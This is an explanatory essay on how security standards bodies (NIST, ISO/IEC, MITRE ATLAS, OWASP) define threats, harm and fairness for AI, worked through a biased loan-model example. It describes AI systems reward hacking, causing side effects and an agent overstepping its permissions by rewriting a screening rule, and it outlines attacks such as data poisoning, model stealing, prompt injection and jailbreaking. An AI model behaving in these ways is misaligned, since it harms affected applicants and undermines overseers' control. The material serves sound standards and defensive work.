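# How security standards bodies came to define fairness and harm as threats

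## What security standards bodies produce, and what they mean by a threat

Security standards bodies publish the shared vocabulary, lists of weaknesses and rules of practice that engineers use to protect computer systems. The most prominent in AI security are NIST, a United States government agency; ISO and IEC, two international organisations that work together; MITRE, an American research company; and OWASP, a volunteer-led foundation. Between 2019 and 2026, these bodies wrote catalogues of what can go wrong with AI systems. The catalogues include familiar security problems, such as stolen data and tampered files, but also biased decisions, harmful output, false information, and AI systems that pursue something other than what their developers or users intended.

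A threat taxonomy is an ordered list of threats, attacks or weaknesses, with names and identifiers. Whether an unfair decision belongs on such a list depends partly on what its compilers mean by a threat. In everyday speech, the word suggests an attacker who deliberately tries to make a system fail or to abuse it. Some official definitions also require an attacker, while others cover a flood, a typing error or a failed disk.

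### The four bodies

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of the US Department of Commerce. It usually releases a draft, collects public comments and then publishes a final text that anyone can download free. Its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) applies to all federal information systems except national security systems, and it helps agencies meet their duties under FISMA, the federal information security law. NIST encourages state and local governments and private companies to use the guide but does not require them to. Its later framework for AI risk is voluntary.

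ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are federations of national standards bodies. Their members send experts to joint committees, one of which, subcommittee SC 27, writes the ISO/IEC 27000 family of standards on information security. The members vote on drafts, and a guide needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote, according to ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014). Voting on a draft of the new ISO/IEC 27000 ran from July to October 2025, and the finished edition came out in July 2026.

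Compliance with these standards is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. On the cover of the draft, ISO/IEC (2025) asked reviewers to consider it as a text that national regulations might later cite. Companies can also ask an outside auditor to certify that they conform to ISO/IEC 27001, the family's set of requirements. Small differences in wording therefore matter. In ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2018), the previous edition of ISO/IEC 27000, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation.

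MITRE is a nonprofit company that runs research centres for the US government. Its best-known security catalogue, ATT&CK, describes the methods intruders use against computer networks, and MITRE later built a counterpart for AI systems. MITRE staff write and revise the entries, drawing on published reports of real intrusions and on contributions from outside analysts. Using ATT&CK is voluntary, and its influence comes largely from its identifiers. Once enough analysts, vendors and government agencies label the same technique with the same number, anyone who doesn't use the numbers has trouble comparing findings with them.

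OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is the least formal of the four. It began in December 2001, became a US nonprofit foundation in 2004 and now hosts more than 275 active projects, which produce code, documentation and standards. OWASP's *Project Policy* (2021) requires each project to have two to five leaders, who must be members and must lead as individuals, not on behalf of an employer. Projects can rise from incubator to lab to flagship status. Their output has no legal force. OWASP's lists, including its most famous, the Top 10 of web application risks, gain authority when companies copy them into contracts, training courses and test plans.

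Only NIST and ISO/IEC issue formal standards. An OWASP list and an ISO/IEC standard may describe the same problem in the same words, but a few volunteers can add an entry to the OWASP list within months, whereas a clause in the ISO/IEC standard needs the consent of national delegations.

### What information security protects

Information security traditionally protects three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality, as ISO/IEC defined it in the 2025 draft, means that no person, organisation or program can see the information without authorisation. Integrity is "accuracy and completeness". Availability means that an authorised user can reach and use the information on demand. At a bank, confidentiality fails when a stranger reads applicants' salaries, integrity fails when someone alters a repayment record, and availability fails when the lending system goes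 down.

Fairness, the absence of unjustified differences in how a system treats people or groups, is not one of the three. A lending system can keep its data secret, correct and available while treating one group worse than another. Integrity comes closest to covering this problem, but how close depends on the definition. If integrity means "accuracy and completeness", records can lack it even when nobody has altered them. United States law defines integrity more narrowly, as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, which puts the focus on interference.

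The standards define a few other terms in relation to these properties. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that a threat can exploit or trigger. According to NIST, vulnerabilities can be found in governance, supply chains and poorly defined business processes as well as in software. An attack is an attempt to do damage or gain unauthorised access, so it requires someone to act deliberately. Risk combines how likely an unwanted event is with how much damage it would do.

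In NIST's guide, a threat source initiates a threat event, which exploits one or more vulnerabilities and leads to an adverse impact. For example, a provisioning server, a machine that sets up accounts and services, may go offline because of a denial-of-service attack, a malicious administrator, an administrative error, a hardware fault or a power failure. The event is the same each time, although only the first two causes involve ill will. To estimate likelihood, an organisation considers an adversary's intent, capability and choice of target, but uses historical evidence and other data for accidents.

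### Threats with and without an attacker

NIST's main definition of a threat covers events that involve no attacker. In SP 800-30, a threat is "any circumstance or event with the potential to adversely impact" an organisation's operations or assets, individuals, other organisations or the nation. NIST recognises four types of threat source: adversarial (hostile attacks), accidental (human errors), structural (failures such as broken hardware or faulty software) and environmental (disasters or accidents beyond the organisation's control).

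The second half of the definition, however, is more restrictive. The damage has to come through an information system, "via unauthorized access, destruction, disclosure, or modification of information", or through denial of service. "Unauthorized" applies to all four actions and not just to access, as NIST's account of impact makes clear by repeating the word before disclosure, modification and destruction. An event can therefore do serious damage and still fall outside the definition, if no one accessed, destroyed, disclosed or modified information without authorization and the service kept running.

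This is also one wording among many. NIST's glossary entry for *threat* collects more than twenty from the agency's own publications and related federal documents. None of them mentions an attacker. Most keep the restriction on how the damage comes about, but a few drop it. SP 800-221, for example, defines a threat as "any circumstance or event with the potential to adversely impact organizational operations". Two NIST teams could therefore both follow official vocabulary and disagree about whether a given failure is a threat.

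ISO/IEC started with a shorter definition. The 2014 edition of ISO/IEC 27000 defined a threat as a "potential cause of an unwanted incident" that may harm a system or organisation (ISO/IEC, 2014). The same edition also refers to "threats of attack, error, nature (for example, flood or fire)", so the breadth was deliberate. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), the risk guide ISO/IEC 27005, contains the current, narrower definition. It replaces "unwanted incident" with "information security incident", which must endanger information security itself. Human sources of risk may still be "intentional or unintentional". In both texts the harm falls on a system or an organisation, whereas NIST's list of those who may be harmed includes individuals.

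ISO/IEC 27000 has meanwhile dropped the older ISO/IEC wording. According to ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the new edition is "no longer a terminology document". IsecT's *Slimline ISO/IEC 27000 published* (2026), a specialist's blog post, reports that 65 definitions were cut and 12 remain. The 2025 draft had no entry for threat, so readers looking for a definition have to turn to ISO/IEC 27005.

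Neighbouring fields have not agreed on what a threat is either. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, hosts a glossary of official definitions for critical infrastructure protection. One defines a threat as "a characterization of an adversary capable of causing undesirable consequences". Another, from a NATO civil emergency committee, includes accidents and natural hazards as well as deliberate attacks.

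STRIDE is a Microsoft method for finding threats while a product is being designed. Its name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing of user identity, tampering with data, repudiability (a user can deny having done something), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), the original STRIDE paper, defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that can have an undesirable effect on system resources such as files or data in transit. It reserved the "malicious intruder" for its definition of an attack. Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modeling, described the paper more narrowly in *20 Years of STRIDE*, writing that it "organized attacks into a model".

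Some of their examples support this. They listed data corruption from faulty code, such as a division by zero, under tampering, and a user accidentally deleting sensitive files under repudiability. But their description of spoofing mentions a "wily hacker", and most of the other examples involve somebody hostile.

Teams introduce the assumption of an adversary mainly through the way they use the method. In Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012), a team first lists the system's processes, data stores, data flows and the outside parties that connect to it. The team then considers the threats that the six letters stand for. A team using this procedure on a lending system would find the forged identity and the altered repayment record. It would probably not find an unjustified difference between groups of applicants, because none of the six letters stands for one.

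ATT&CK stands for Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge. A tactic is an adversary's goal at some stage of an intrusion, such as getting into a network or stealing data, and a technique is a way of reaching that goal. Floods and clerical errors have no goals, so they fall outside the scheme. This suits ATT&CK's purpose. *Evaluation of Comprehensive Taxonomies for Information Technology Threats* explains that security teams exchange threat intelligence mainly to tell each other what adversaries are doing, and that several taxonomies exist to give them a common language for it. The article also warns that threats to information technology may have accidental, environmental, political or economic sources. MITRE never offered ATT&CK as a general definition of threats, but an organisation that relies on it alone will list only threats that come from attackers.

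### Hazard and harm

Safety engineers, who work on things like machine guards and toys, have a separate vocabulary. Their main reference for it is ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is written for people who draft standards. Guide 51 defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", and harm as injury to people or their health, or damage to property or the environment. Neither definition depends on intent, so a sharp edge is a hazard whether a careless designer left it there or a saboteur filed it. Drafters must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as what a child may do with a product, and this doesn't require ill will either.

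A hazard in this sense looks much like a threat in NIST's sense, and some writers doubt that the two words need separating. CIPedia's *Hazard* notes how similar the definitions are, but it also records an EU definition that limits hazards to accidental or natural phenomena. Neither Guide 51 nor NIST follows that usage, which would reserve "hazard" for accidents and "threat" for attacks.

The more important difference is whose loss counts. Guide 51 starts with harm to people, property and the environment, and defines a tolerable risk as one that people accept "based on the current values of society". ISO/IEC 27005 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the objectives are those of the organisation doing the assessment. Harm to a customer counts in such an assessment when it interferes with those objectives, or when the organisation has made the customer's welfare one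 of them.

Guide 51 defines harm more narrowly than it first appears to. For people, its 1999 edition limited harm to "physical injury", and Electropedia's *harm* (2013), an entry in IEC's online dictionary, uses the same wording. The 2014 edition dropped "physical", which allows for psychological injury, but it still leaves out much that people ordinarily call harm, such as lost income, a damaged reputation or discrimination. Most writing on AI uses the word more widely, to mean injury or loss to people, organisations, property or society.

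### The loan case

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to decide on loan applications, and the model refuses creditworthy applicants from one group more often than equally creditworthy applicants from others. This is harmful bias, meaning an unjustified difference in treatment that does damage. The refusals can arise in at least three ways.

In the first version, loan officers turned the group down too readily for years, so the bank's files hold few examples of members who borrowed and repaid. A model trained on those files repeats the pattern. In the second version, an outsider gains access to the training data and adds false defaults under the names of people from the group. Security researchers call this data poisoning. In the third version, the bank gives an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out steps on its own, the task of cutting defaults. The agent finds that applicants from certain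 postcodes default slightly more often and begins to refuse them all. Most of the group's members live in those areas, so postcode serves as a proxy for the group.

The applicants have the same experience in every version, but the definitions classify the versions differently. The last row of the table is about a hazard, the closest term to "threat" in Guide 51.

| Definition | Skewed records | Poisoned data | Agent's proxy |
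|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, SP 800-30 | No | Yes | Only if the agent changes information without authority |
| NIST, SP 800-221 | Yes, if the bank's operations could suffer | Yes | Yes, if the bank's operations could suffer |
| ISO/IEC 27000, 2014 edition | Yes, if the bank could suffer | Yes | Yes, if the bank could suffer |
| ISO/IEC 27005, 2022 edition | Arguable | Yes | Only if information security is at stake |
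| Kohnfelder and Garg (STRIDE) | No | Yes | Only if the agent exceeds its permissions |
| MITRE ATT&CK | No | Yes | No |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 (hazard) | No | No | No |

The poisoned data case is the easiest to classify as a threat. An adversary has changed information without authorisation, which is tampering in STRIDE and an adversarial threat event in NIST's guide. ATT&CK also lists data manipulation. A security team that had never heard of fairness would still treat the case as its responsibility, and would do so just as readily if the false records had favoured the group. Only Guide 51 does not cover the case, because a refused loan does not injure anyone's health or damage property.

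The definitions in the table exclude the skewed records for different reasons. ATT&CK excludes them because nobody attacked anything. NIST's guide, SP 800-30, accepts human error as a source of threats and individuals as victims, but it requires the damage to come through unauthorised handling of information or a loss of service. The loan officers had every right to enter their decisions, no one altered the files afterwards, and the system never went down. An unfair loan refusal may be a human error of the kind NIST has in mind, but it would still not meet that requirement. Kohnfelder and Garg's definition excludes the case because the undesirable effect has to fall on the system's resources, and the files are intact.

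ISO/IEC 27005 leaves more room for argument. The bank's records are a complete history of its decisions but incomplete evidence of who repays loans, because they lack every loan that the bank should have made and did not. Someone who takes "completeness" to cover that evidence can call the gap a failure of integrity, and so bring the case within information security without an attacker. This reading is a stretch, because SC 27 wrote the definition for an organisation's information, and an organisation can hardly be said to have lost loans that it never made. The broad wordings in SP 800-221 and the 2014 edition of ISO/IEC 27000 avoid this difficulty, but under them the skewed model is a threat because the bank might face lawsuits or lose its good name. If the refusals did not harm the bank, they would not count as a threat, however much they harmed the applicants.

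The agent is the hardest of the three to classify, because its classification depends on what the bank allowed it to do. If the bank let the agent choose its own screening criteria, the agent made no unauthorised change under SP 800-30. If the agent rewrote a rule it had no permission to change, the applicants receive the same refusals and are no worse off, but the refusals now result from an unauthorised modification. The case then qualifies as a threat under NIST's guide and as elevation of privilege or tampering under STRIDE.

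## Harm as the outcome of an attack: from Microsoft's failure list to MITRE ATLAS

Before 2019, researchers usually catalogued attacks on machine learning separately from its accidents. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard put both on a single list in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019). They wanted engineers, lawyers and policymakers to share a vocabulary for a literature that had produced more than 200 papers on attacks alone in two years. In 2020, Microsoft and MITRE started a separate catalogue for security analysts, which covered only attacks and became MITRE ATLAS. In 2022, ATLAS added an entry for harm to people outside the system, as something that an adversary brings about.

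### Microsoft's 2019 failure list

The list has 17 entries, 11 intentional and 6 unintentional. An intentional failure is the work of an adversary who tries to subvert the system for her own ends. An unintentional failure occurs when a system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

| Failure | What happens | Does the attacker break access rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation attack | The attacker alters a query to get a chosen response | No |
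| Poisoning attack | The attacker contaminates the training phase | No |
| Model inversion | The attacker recovers private features through careful queries | No |
| Membership inference | The attacker works out whether a given record was in the training data | No |
| Model stealing | The attacker rebuilds the model by querying it | No |
| Reprogramming | The attacker makes the system do a task its creator never intended | No |
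| Physical adversarial example | The attacker fools the system with an object, such as 3D-printed eyewear | No |
| Malicious provider | The model's supplier recovers the customer's training data | Yes |
| Supply chain attack | The attacker compromises a model that other people download | Yes |
| Backdoor | A malicious supplier hides behaviour that a trigger sets off | Yes |
| Software dependencies | The attacker exploits an ordinary software bug | Yes |
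| Reward hacking | The system acts in unintended ways because its stated reward differs from the true one | No attacker |
| Side effects | The system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal | No attacker |
| Distributional shift | The system cannot adapt to conditions unlike those of its tests | No attacker |
| Natural adversarial examples | The system misreads an input that nobody altered | No attacker |
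| Common corruption | The system cannot handle tilted, zoomed or noisy images | No attacker |
| Incomplete testing | The developers never test the system in realistic conditions | No attacker |

Seven of the eleven attacks break no traditional rule about access. To steal a model, for example, the attacker sends it queries as a customer would. Researchers used this method to copy a credit-risk model on BigML, a commercial service, with 1,150 queries in ten minutes. Poisoning may not require a break-in either. In the loan case, the outsider had to reach the bank's files, but the people who corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, needed only a Twitter account. Siva Kumar and colleagues were therefore already broadening the usual idea of a security problem. They noticed that developers and lawyers kept comparing the new failures to familiar attacks such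 as data theft, and tried to show where the comparison failed.

For each attack, the list gives the property it compromises: confidentiality, integrity or availability. Integrity here means that only authorised parties can modify the system. But the list also puts perturbation attacks under integrity, and in these the attacker changes only the query, so in practice the label also covers wrong answers from an intact model. A model can also give a wrong answer by misreading an unaltered photograph, but for this and the other five unintentional failures the list gives "Safety of the system". The main difference between an integrity failure and a safety failure on this list is whether somebody caused it on purpose.

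Harm to people appears in the list's examples but is not one of its categories. In one experiment, researchers added malicious samples to the training data of a model that set doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. At a poisoning rate of 8%, the dose changed by about 75% for half of the patients. An error of that size could injure someone, but the list classifies the attack as a violation of the model's integrity. No entry mentions bias or discrimination.

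### The source of the unintentional failures

Three of the six unintentional failures come from AI safety research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can arise from the poor design of an AI system. The paper sorts accidents by where the design process goes wrong and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

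A designer may give the robot the wrong objective. If the robot is rewarded only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase in its path, because the objective does not cover vases. This is a negative side effect. If the robot is rewarded when it sees no mess in the office, it may switch off its own vision, which is reward hacking. A designer may also know the right objective but find it impractical to check the robot against it often enough, a problem that Amodei and colleagues call scalable oversight. Even with the right objective, the robot may learn badly. It may try something dangerous while exploring, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, a problem they call safe exploration. It may also carry habits from the office to a factory floor where they are unsafe, which they call distributional shift.

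Siva Kumar and colleagues adopted side effects, reward hacking and distributional shift, and copied the passage about the vase word for word. They left out scalable oversight and safe exploration. Their other three unintentional failures draw on later research, mostly about image recognition. Some of those researchers questioned the emphasis on attackers, arguing that a stop sign blown over by the wind is a more realistic danger to a self-driving car than one that somebody has subtly altered.

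*Concrete Problems* expressed strong support for work on security, fairness, privacy, economics and policy, but focused on accidents, which it called "another class of problem". Microsoft's list covered both accidents and security but still left out fairness.

Even so, the 2016 categories fit parts of the loan case quite well. The bank told its agent to cut defaults but did not say who should bear the burden, so the refusals in certain postcodes are a side effect, much like the broken vase. (An agent that refused every applicant would cut defaults to zero, which would be reward hacking.) The skewed records also fit, since Amodei and colleagues trace some accidents to "insufficient or poorly curated training data". The 2019 list has no entry for bad data that nobody poisoned. If the bank had never checked how the model treated the group, an engineer could file the skewed records under incomplete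 testing, but that entry would cover only the bank's failure to notice the problem.

Papers outside security continued to discuss the unintentional failures. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) repeats four of the six and adds another, the inadequate specification of values in a system's objectives. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the original problems with real cases and looks for aspects that existing frameworks do not adequately address.

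Inside Microsoft, the list became part of security practice. Engineers who built machine learning systems now had to look for threats before deployment, and incident responders received a guide to rating the severity of what they found. The list's name also changed. An index of Microsoft's security documentation lists it as "Threat taxonomy". Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* calls it an "Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Taxonomy", and so do Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) in the severity guide. Taken literally, that name classes accidents, such as a robot breaking a vase, as adversarial threats. Probably nobody meant this, since the severity guide is for security issues and the threat modeling guidance tells teams to assume that someone has poisoned their data. The label seems to have been shorthand for the part of the list that security teams used. It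 is still an early instance of accidents being called threats without anyone having argued that they should be.

### The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix

In October 2020, Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, with contributions from 11 organisations, including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) explains the need for the matrix by citing a survey of 28 businesses. Of these, 25 said that they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, and security analysts in particular tended to see the danger as futuristic.

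The matrix was for those analysts. "We think that securing ML systems is an infosec problem," Microsoft wrote, and it structured the matrix like ATT&CK so that analysts would not have to learn a new framework. The matrix listed "techniques employed by malicious adversaries in subverting ML systems", and Microsoft and MITRE included only those they had found to work against systems in commercial use.

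This left no place for unintentional failures such as distributional shift, which happen without anyone pursuing a goal. Microsoft still recommended the older list to engineers and policymakers in the same announcement. But the two audiences now had different documents, and only the one for engineers and policymakers covered accidents.

The division made practical sense, because an analyst who watches a network for intruders can do little about a model's badly chosen objective. But it separated failures with a common cause. According to MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*, attacks on machine learning are possible because of "inherent limitations underlying ML algorithms", whereas ordinary security flaws belong to particular software or hardware. The same limitations can make a model misread a photograph that nobody has altered. The 2019 list had entries for both attacks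 and accidental errors like this one, but the matrix kept only the attacks.

The early case studies follow the same pattern. MITRE's *Case Studies Page* lists 11, and most of the titles describe an attack, such as the poisoning of Tay or the evasion of an antivirus product. One title, "ClearviewAI Misconfiguration", describes a mistake, but a misconfiguration is an ordinary vulnerability, so it still fits in a catalogue of attacks.

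### How an ATLAS entry works

In 2021 the matrix became ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. The project's original page, MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix*, describes ATLAS as a renamed, interactive release of the matrix. The catalogue grew from 30 techniques and 15 case studies in October 2021 (MITRE, 2021) to 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025).

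The main kinds of entry in ATLAS are tactics, techniques, case studies and mitigations. The first two terms mean the same as in ATT&CK, and a technique may have more specific sub-techniques. A case study describes an actual attack or a demonstration of one, and a mitigation is a defence. The data file behind MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) lists its creation date as the day after Microsoft announced the matrix. The file's July 2026 release contains 16 tactics and 37 mitigations.

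Data poisoning shows how ATLAS connects tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies. Under the tactic Persistence, an adversary tries to keep a foothold in a system, for instance by leaving poisoned training data behind. This technique is called Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020). Its mitigations include Sanitize Training Data, which means finding and removing the poisoned records, and Maintain AI Dataset Provenance, which means recording where data came from and who changed it. In one case study, VirusTotal Poisoning, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed a suspicious surge in samples of one ransomware family on a virus-sharing platform. Somebody had used a tool to generate mutant variants of a single file.

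Every level of this structure includes an adversary. Fourteen of the sixteen tactics begin with "The adversary is trying", and the other two differ only in the verb. Each case study is either an incident or an exercise and lists an actor and a target, although the VirusTotal case lists its actor as "Unknown". Since 2025, techniques have also carried a maturity rating. A technique is "Feasible" if it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. Accidents alone cannot raise a harm's rating, however often they occur.

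Outside companies have a say in what ATLAS covers. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) lists the banks National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered among the participants in the project that develops ATLAS, and reports that new versions now appear monthly. The project accepts proposals for techniques, mitigations and case studies from the wider community. A bank that wanted ATLAS to cover unfair lending could therefore submit a proposal, but it would have to describe unfair lending as something an adversary does.

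### External Harms

Most techniques in ATLAS concern what happens to a system, but External Harms (AML.T0048) concerns the resulting harm to people and organisations. MITRE's *External Harms*, a page in its companion catalogue of defences, defines the entry and calls it an "offensive technique". Under this definition, an adversary who has got into a victim's system misuses that access, or what the system can do, to cause harm outside it. The harms may fall on the victim organisation, its users or the general public.

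MITRE created the entry on 27 October 2022 and added four sub-techniques, for financial, reputational, societal and user harm, on 25 October 2023. On the same day it added entries for prompt injection (planting instructions that a language model then follows) and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules). A fifth sub-technique, for the theft of AI intellectual property, dates from May 2021, before the main entry existed, so MITRE evidently moved it there later.

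The four sub-techniques for harm differ in how explicitly they mention an attack:

- **Financial Harm** is a loss of money or property "due to theft, fraud or forgery", or because of pressure to pay the adversary.
- **Reputational Harm** is "a degradation of public perception and trust in organizations", for example after a scandal or a false impersonation.
- **Societal Harm** reaches "the general public or specific vulnerable groups", and the example is children who see vulgar content.
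- **User Harm** may be financial or reputational, among other things, and is "directed at or felt by individual victims of the attack".

Reputational Harm and Societal Harm are sub-techniques, or more specific forms, of External Harms, which requires an adversary who abuses access to a system. Accidents therefore do not belong under either sub-technique, even though the two definitions would cover them if read alone. A chatbot can show vulgar content to children, and a company can cause a scandal, without any adversary.

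External Harms does not quite fit under its own tactic, Impact. The adversary's aim there is to "manipulate, interrupt, erode confidence in, or destroy your AI systems and data", and the description refers to disrupting availability or compromising integrity, but a defrauded customer is neither a system nor data. By adding the entry, MITRE extended the set of victims beyond the organisation that runs the system, which ISO/IEC's definitions of a threat do not do, but it did not widen the set of causes.

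Case studies give little support for a broader reading. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial site that republishes ATLAS data, lists PoisonGPT under Reputational Harm. In this 2023 exercise, researchers at Mithril Security altered a freely available language model so that it returned a false fact, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public collection of such models. The researchers were not malicious, but they played the part of an attacker and chose the false fact on purpose. A model that produced the same falsehood without being tampered with could have misled just as many people, but it would not have become a case study of this kind.

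PromptRiskDB's *External Harms* lists no mitigations for the technique. The omission is understandable if harm is the last step of an attack, because defenders can then prevent it by stopping an earlier step, and ATLAS has many mitigations for those. An accident has no earlier hostile step to stop, so a team worried about accidental harm would get little help from this part of the catalogue.

Some of the accidents on Microsoft's 2019 list reappear in the July 2026 release of ATLAS, but in other roles. The mitigation Validate AI Model includes monitoring a model's training data for drift, because drift "may indicate data tampering and poisoning". ATLAS thus treats a shift in the data as a possible sign of an attack, whereas Microsoft's list counted it as a failure in itself. Bias appears in the mitigation Generative AI Model Alignment, which covers training a model to follow human values or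 an organisation's goals, with "reducing biases" as one aim. False output similarly appears as something attackers can exploit, in a technique where they register the software packages or websites that a language model has made up.

### The loan case in ATLAS

ATLAS can record almost all of the poisoned-data attack. The outsider's access to the bank's training data belongs under Initial Access, and adding the false defaults is Training Data Poisoning. The refusals that follow are External Harms. Of these, User Harm fits best, since the applicants are "individual victims of the attack" even if they never use the lending system. Societal Harm would fit if the group counts as vulnerable. Financial Harm is a poor match because a refused loan is not a loss through theft, fraud or forgery. But none of these entries mentions discrimination. An analyst could record that the attack harmed applicants,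 but would have to explain in free text that it harmed only one group.

ATLAS does not cover the skewed records. The loan officers were not adversaries, so no tactic describes what they did, and External Harms applies only as the outcome of an attack. The advice about drift would not help the bank find the problem either, because the officers had turned the group down too readily for years and the data may look stable. A monitor that looks for sudden changes could miss the bias, and might even raise an alarm when the bank started to correct it.

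ATLAS can record the agent's refusals only if an adversary caused them. For example, the technique Modify AI Agent Configuration would cover someone rewriting the agent's instructions so that it rejects certain postcodes. No technique covers an agent that finds the postcode shortcut by itself, although the result would count as a side effect in Microsoft's 2019 list. Microsoft returned to agent failures without an attacker in a separate list in 2025. The alignment mitigation in ATLAS does recommend training agents to stay within the scope of the task, which might have prevented the refusals if the bank had defined the task more carefully. The entry for Deploy AI Agent also notes that an agent may decide for itself how to reach a goal, but it describes an intruder's agent and treats this independence as "a loss of control for the adversary".

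## Fairness as a property listed beside security: NIST and ISO

ATLAS covers harm to people only when an adversary causes it. NIST and ISO/IEC instead listed fairness, or the bias that undermines it, alongside security as a separate concern that an AI system has to address. An unfair loan model could then count as defective even if nobody had attacked it, without anyone having to call its unfairness a threat. NIST had already treated privacy in much the same way.

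### The privacy precedent

Until 2017, NIST's guidance on trustworthy systems dealt mainly with confidentiality, integrity and availability. Brooks, Garcia and colleagues (2017), in *An Introduction to Privacy Engineering and Risk Management in Federal Systems*, argued that this left out a large part of privacy. Smart meters, one of their examples, record a household's electricity use in enough detail to show when people are at home and which appliances they are running. Some American communities objected to the meters mainly because of what the data revealed, and better security would not have answered that objection, though they also had some doubt that the utilities could keep the data secure.

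The report, NISTIR 8062, distinguishes two models of risk. In the security model, unauthorised activity leads to a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. In the "byproduct risk model", processing that the organisation planned and authorised harms people as a side effect. Security tools can cause this kind of harm themselves. For example, software that constantly monitors users' activity may record facts about them that have nothing to do with security.

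An assessor following NIST's security guide, SP 800-30, looks for a threat source, such as a hostile outsider or a careless administrator. Brooks and colleagues instead asked how likely each of the system's own operations was to create a problem for individuals, and how serious the problem would be. They called an operation that creates such a problem a "problematic data action". They also proposed that engineers use predictability, manageability and disassociability as objectives alongside the three traditional security objectives. Roughly, people should be able to foresee what will happen to their data, operators should be able to correct or delete it, and the system should link it to individuals no more than it needs to.

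NIST's engineers already had discrimination in mind. They cited a privacy assessment of a genetic research programme for US veterans, which warned that someone could use the information to discriminate against a group in employment or insurance. The byproduct model also fits the skewed records in the loan case well, because the bank and its officers had authority for everything they did. SP 800-30 leaves the case out for the same reason. When NIST's engineers faced this gap in privacy, they wrote a second risk model instead of broadening the definition of a threat.

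### Three kinds of bias

NIST's main work on bias, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (SP 1270), came five years later. In it, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) warned that biases can do harm "regardless of intent". They sorted bias by its source, rather than listing attackers and techniques as a security catalogue does.

They began with the statistical meaning of the word. A bias distorts every measurement in the same direction, whereas random errors balance out over many measurements. ISO's general definition of bias is the degree to which a reference value "deviates from the truth". NIST found this view too narrow to convey the full range of risks from biased AI. In the loan case, for example, a model that perfectly predicted the old loan officers' decisions would have no error when tested against those decisions, but it would repeat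 every unfair refusal.

SP 1270 therefore has three categories:

- **Systemic bias** comes from institutions that operate in ways that disadvantage certain groups, even if nobody in them is prejudiced.
- **Statistical and computational bias** comes from data and algorithms, often because a sample does not represent the population.
- **Human bias** comes from the way people interpret information or fill in what is missing. Digital Watch's *Socio-technical approach is needed to mitigate bias in AI, NIST report argues* gives the example of authorities who judge people by the neighbourhood they live in.

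A single unfair model can involve all three. At the bank, officers made the original refusals (human), lending practices let the pattern continue for years (systemic), and the resulting files contained too few group members who had repaid (statistical). Cleaning the data would fix only part of the problem. NIST made this the core message of its announcement, recommending that developers look beyond data and machine learning to the "broader societal factors" that shape technology.

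This approach covers causes that a threat model would probably miss, but it gives engineers less they can act on. A security team can block an intruder or remove a poisoned file, but it cannot change a bank's lending history. NIST described SP 1270 as only "a first step on the roadmap" towards detailed guidance.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST listed security and fairness together in its AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress had called for in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. More than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework*. Version 1.0, released on 26 January 2023, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system, including "secure and resilient" and "fair with harmful bias managed" (NIST, 2023). The other five concern validity and reliability, safety, accountability and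 transparency, explainability and interpretability, and privacy.

Security and fairness therefore sit on the same level, but NIST did not define them in the same way.

| | Secure and resilient | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The system keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability, and copes with unexpected events | The organisation addresses equality and equity, including harmful bias and discrimination |
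| Typical problems | Inputs crafted to fool the model, data poisoning, theft of models or training data | Systemic, computational and statistical, and human-cognitive bias |
| Role of intent | Security deals with attacks; resilience also covers events that nobody intended | Each kind of bias can occur without prejudice or discriminatory intent |
| What NIST recommends | Prevent unauthorised access and use, prepare to respond to and recover from attacks, and apply NIST's existing security frameworks | Consider and manage all three kinds of bias, and recognise that ideas of fairness differ between cultures and applications |

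NIST does not use the word "threat" in its account of fairness. It treats unfairness as a source of "negative AI risks", a term that covers any damage an AI system may do, and gives "highly secure but unfair systems" as one example of an undesirable result. The poisoned loan data can count as both a security failure, because an outsider tampered with the records, and a fairness failure, because the model then mistreats a group.

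To put the characteristics into practice, an organisation works through four functions. It assigns responsibility and builds a culture of risk management (Govern), works out the context in which the system will operate and who may be affected (Map), tests the system (Measure), and decides what to do about the results (Manage). Under Measure, the organisation evaluates security and resilience and documents what it finds, and does the same for fairness and bias. At the bank, that would mean testing whether an outsider can corrupt the lending records and comparing refusals between groups.

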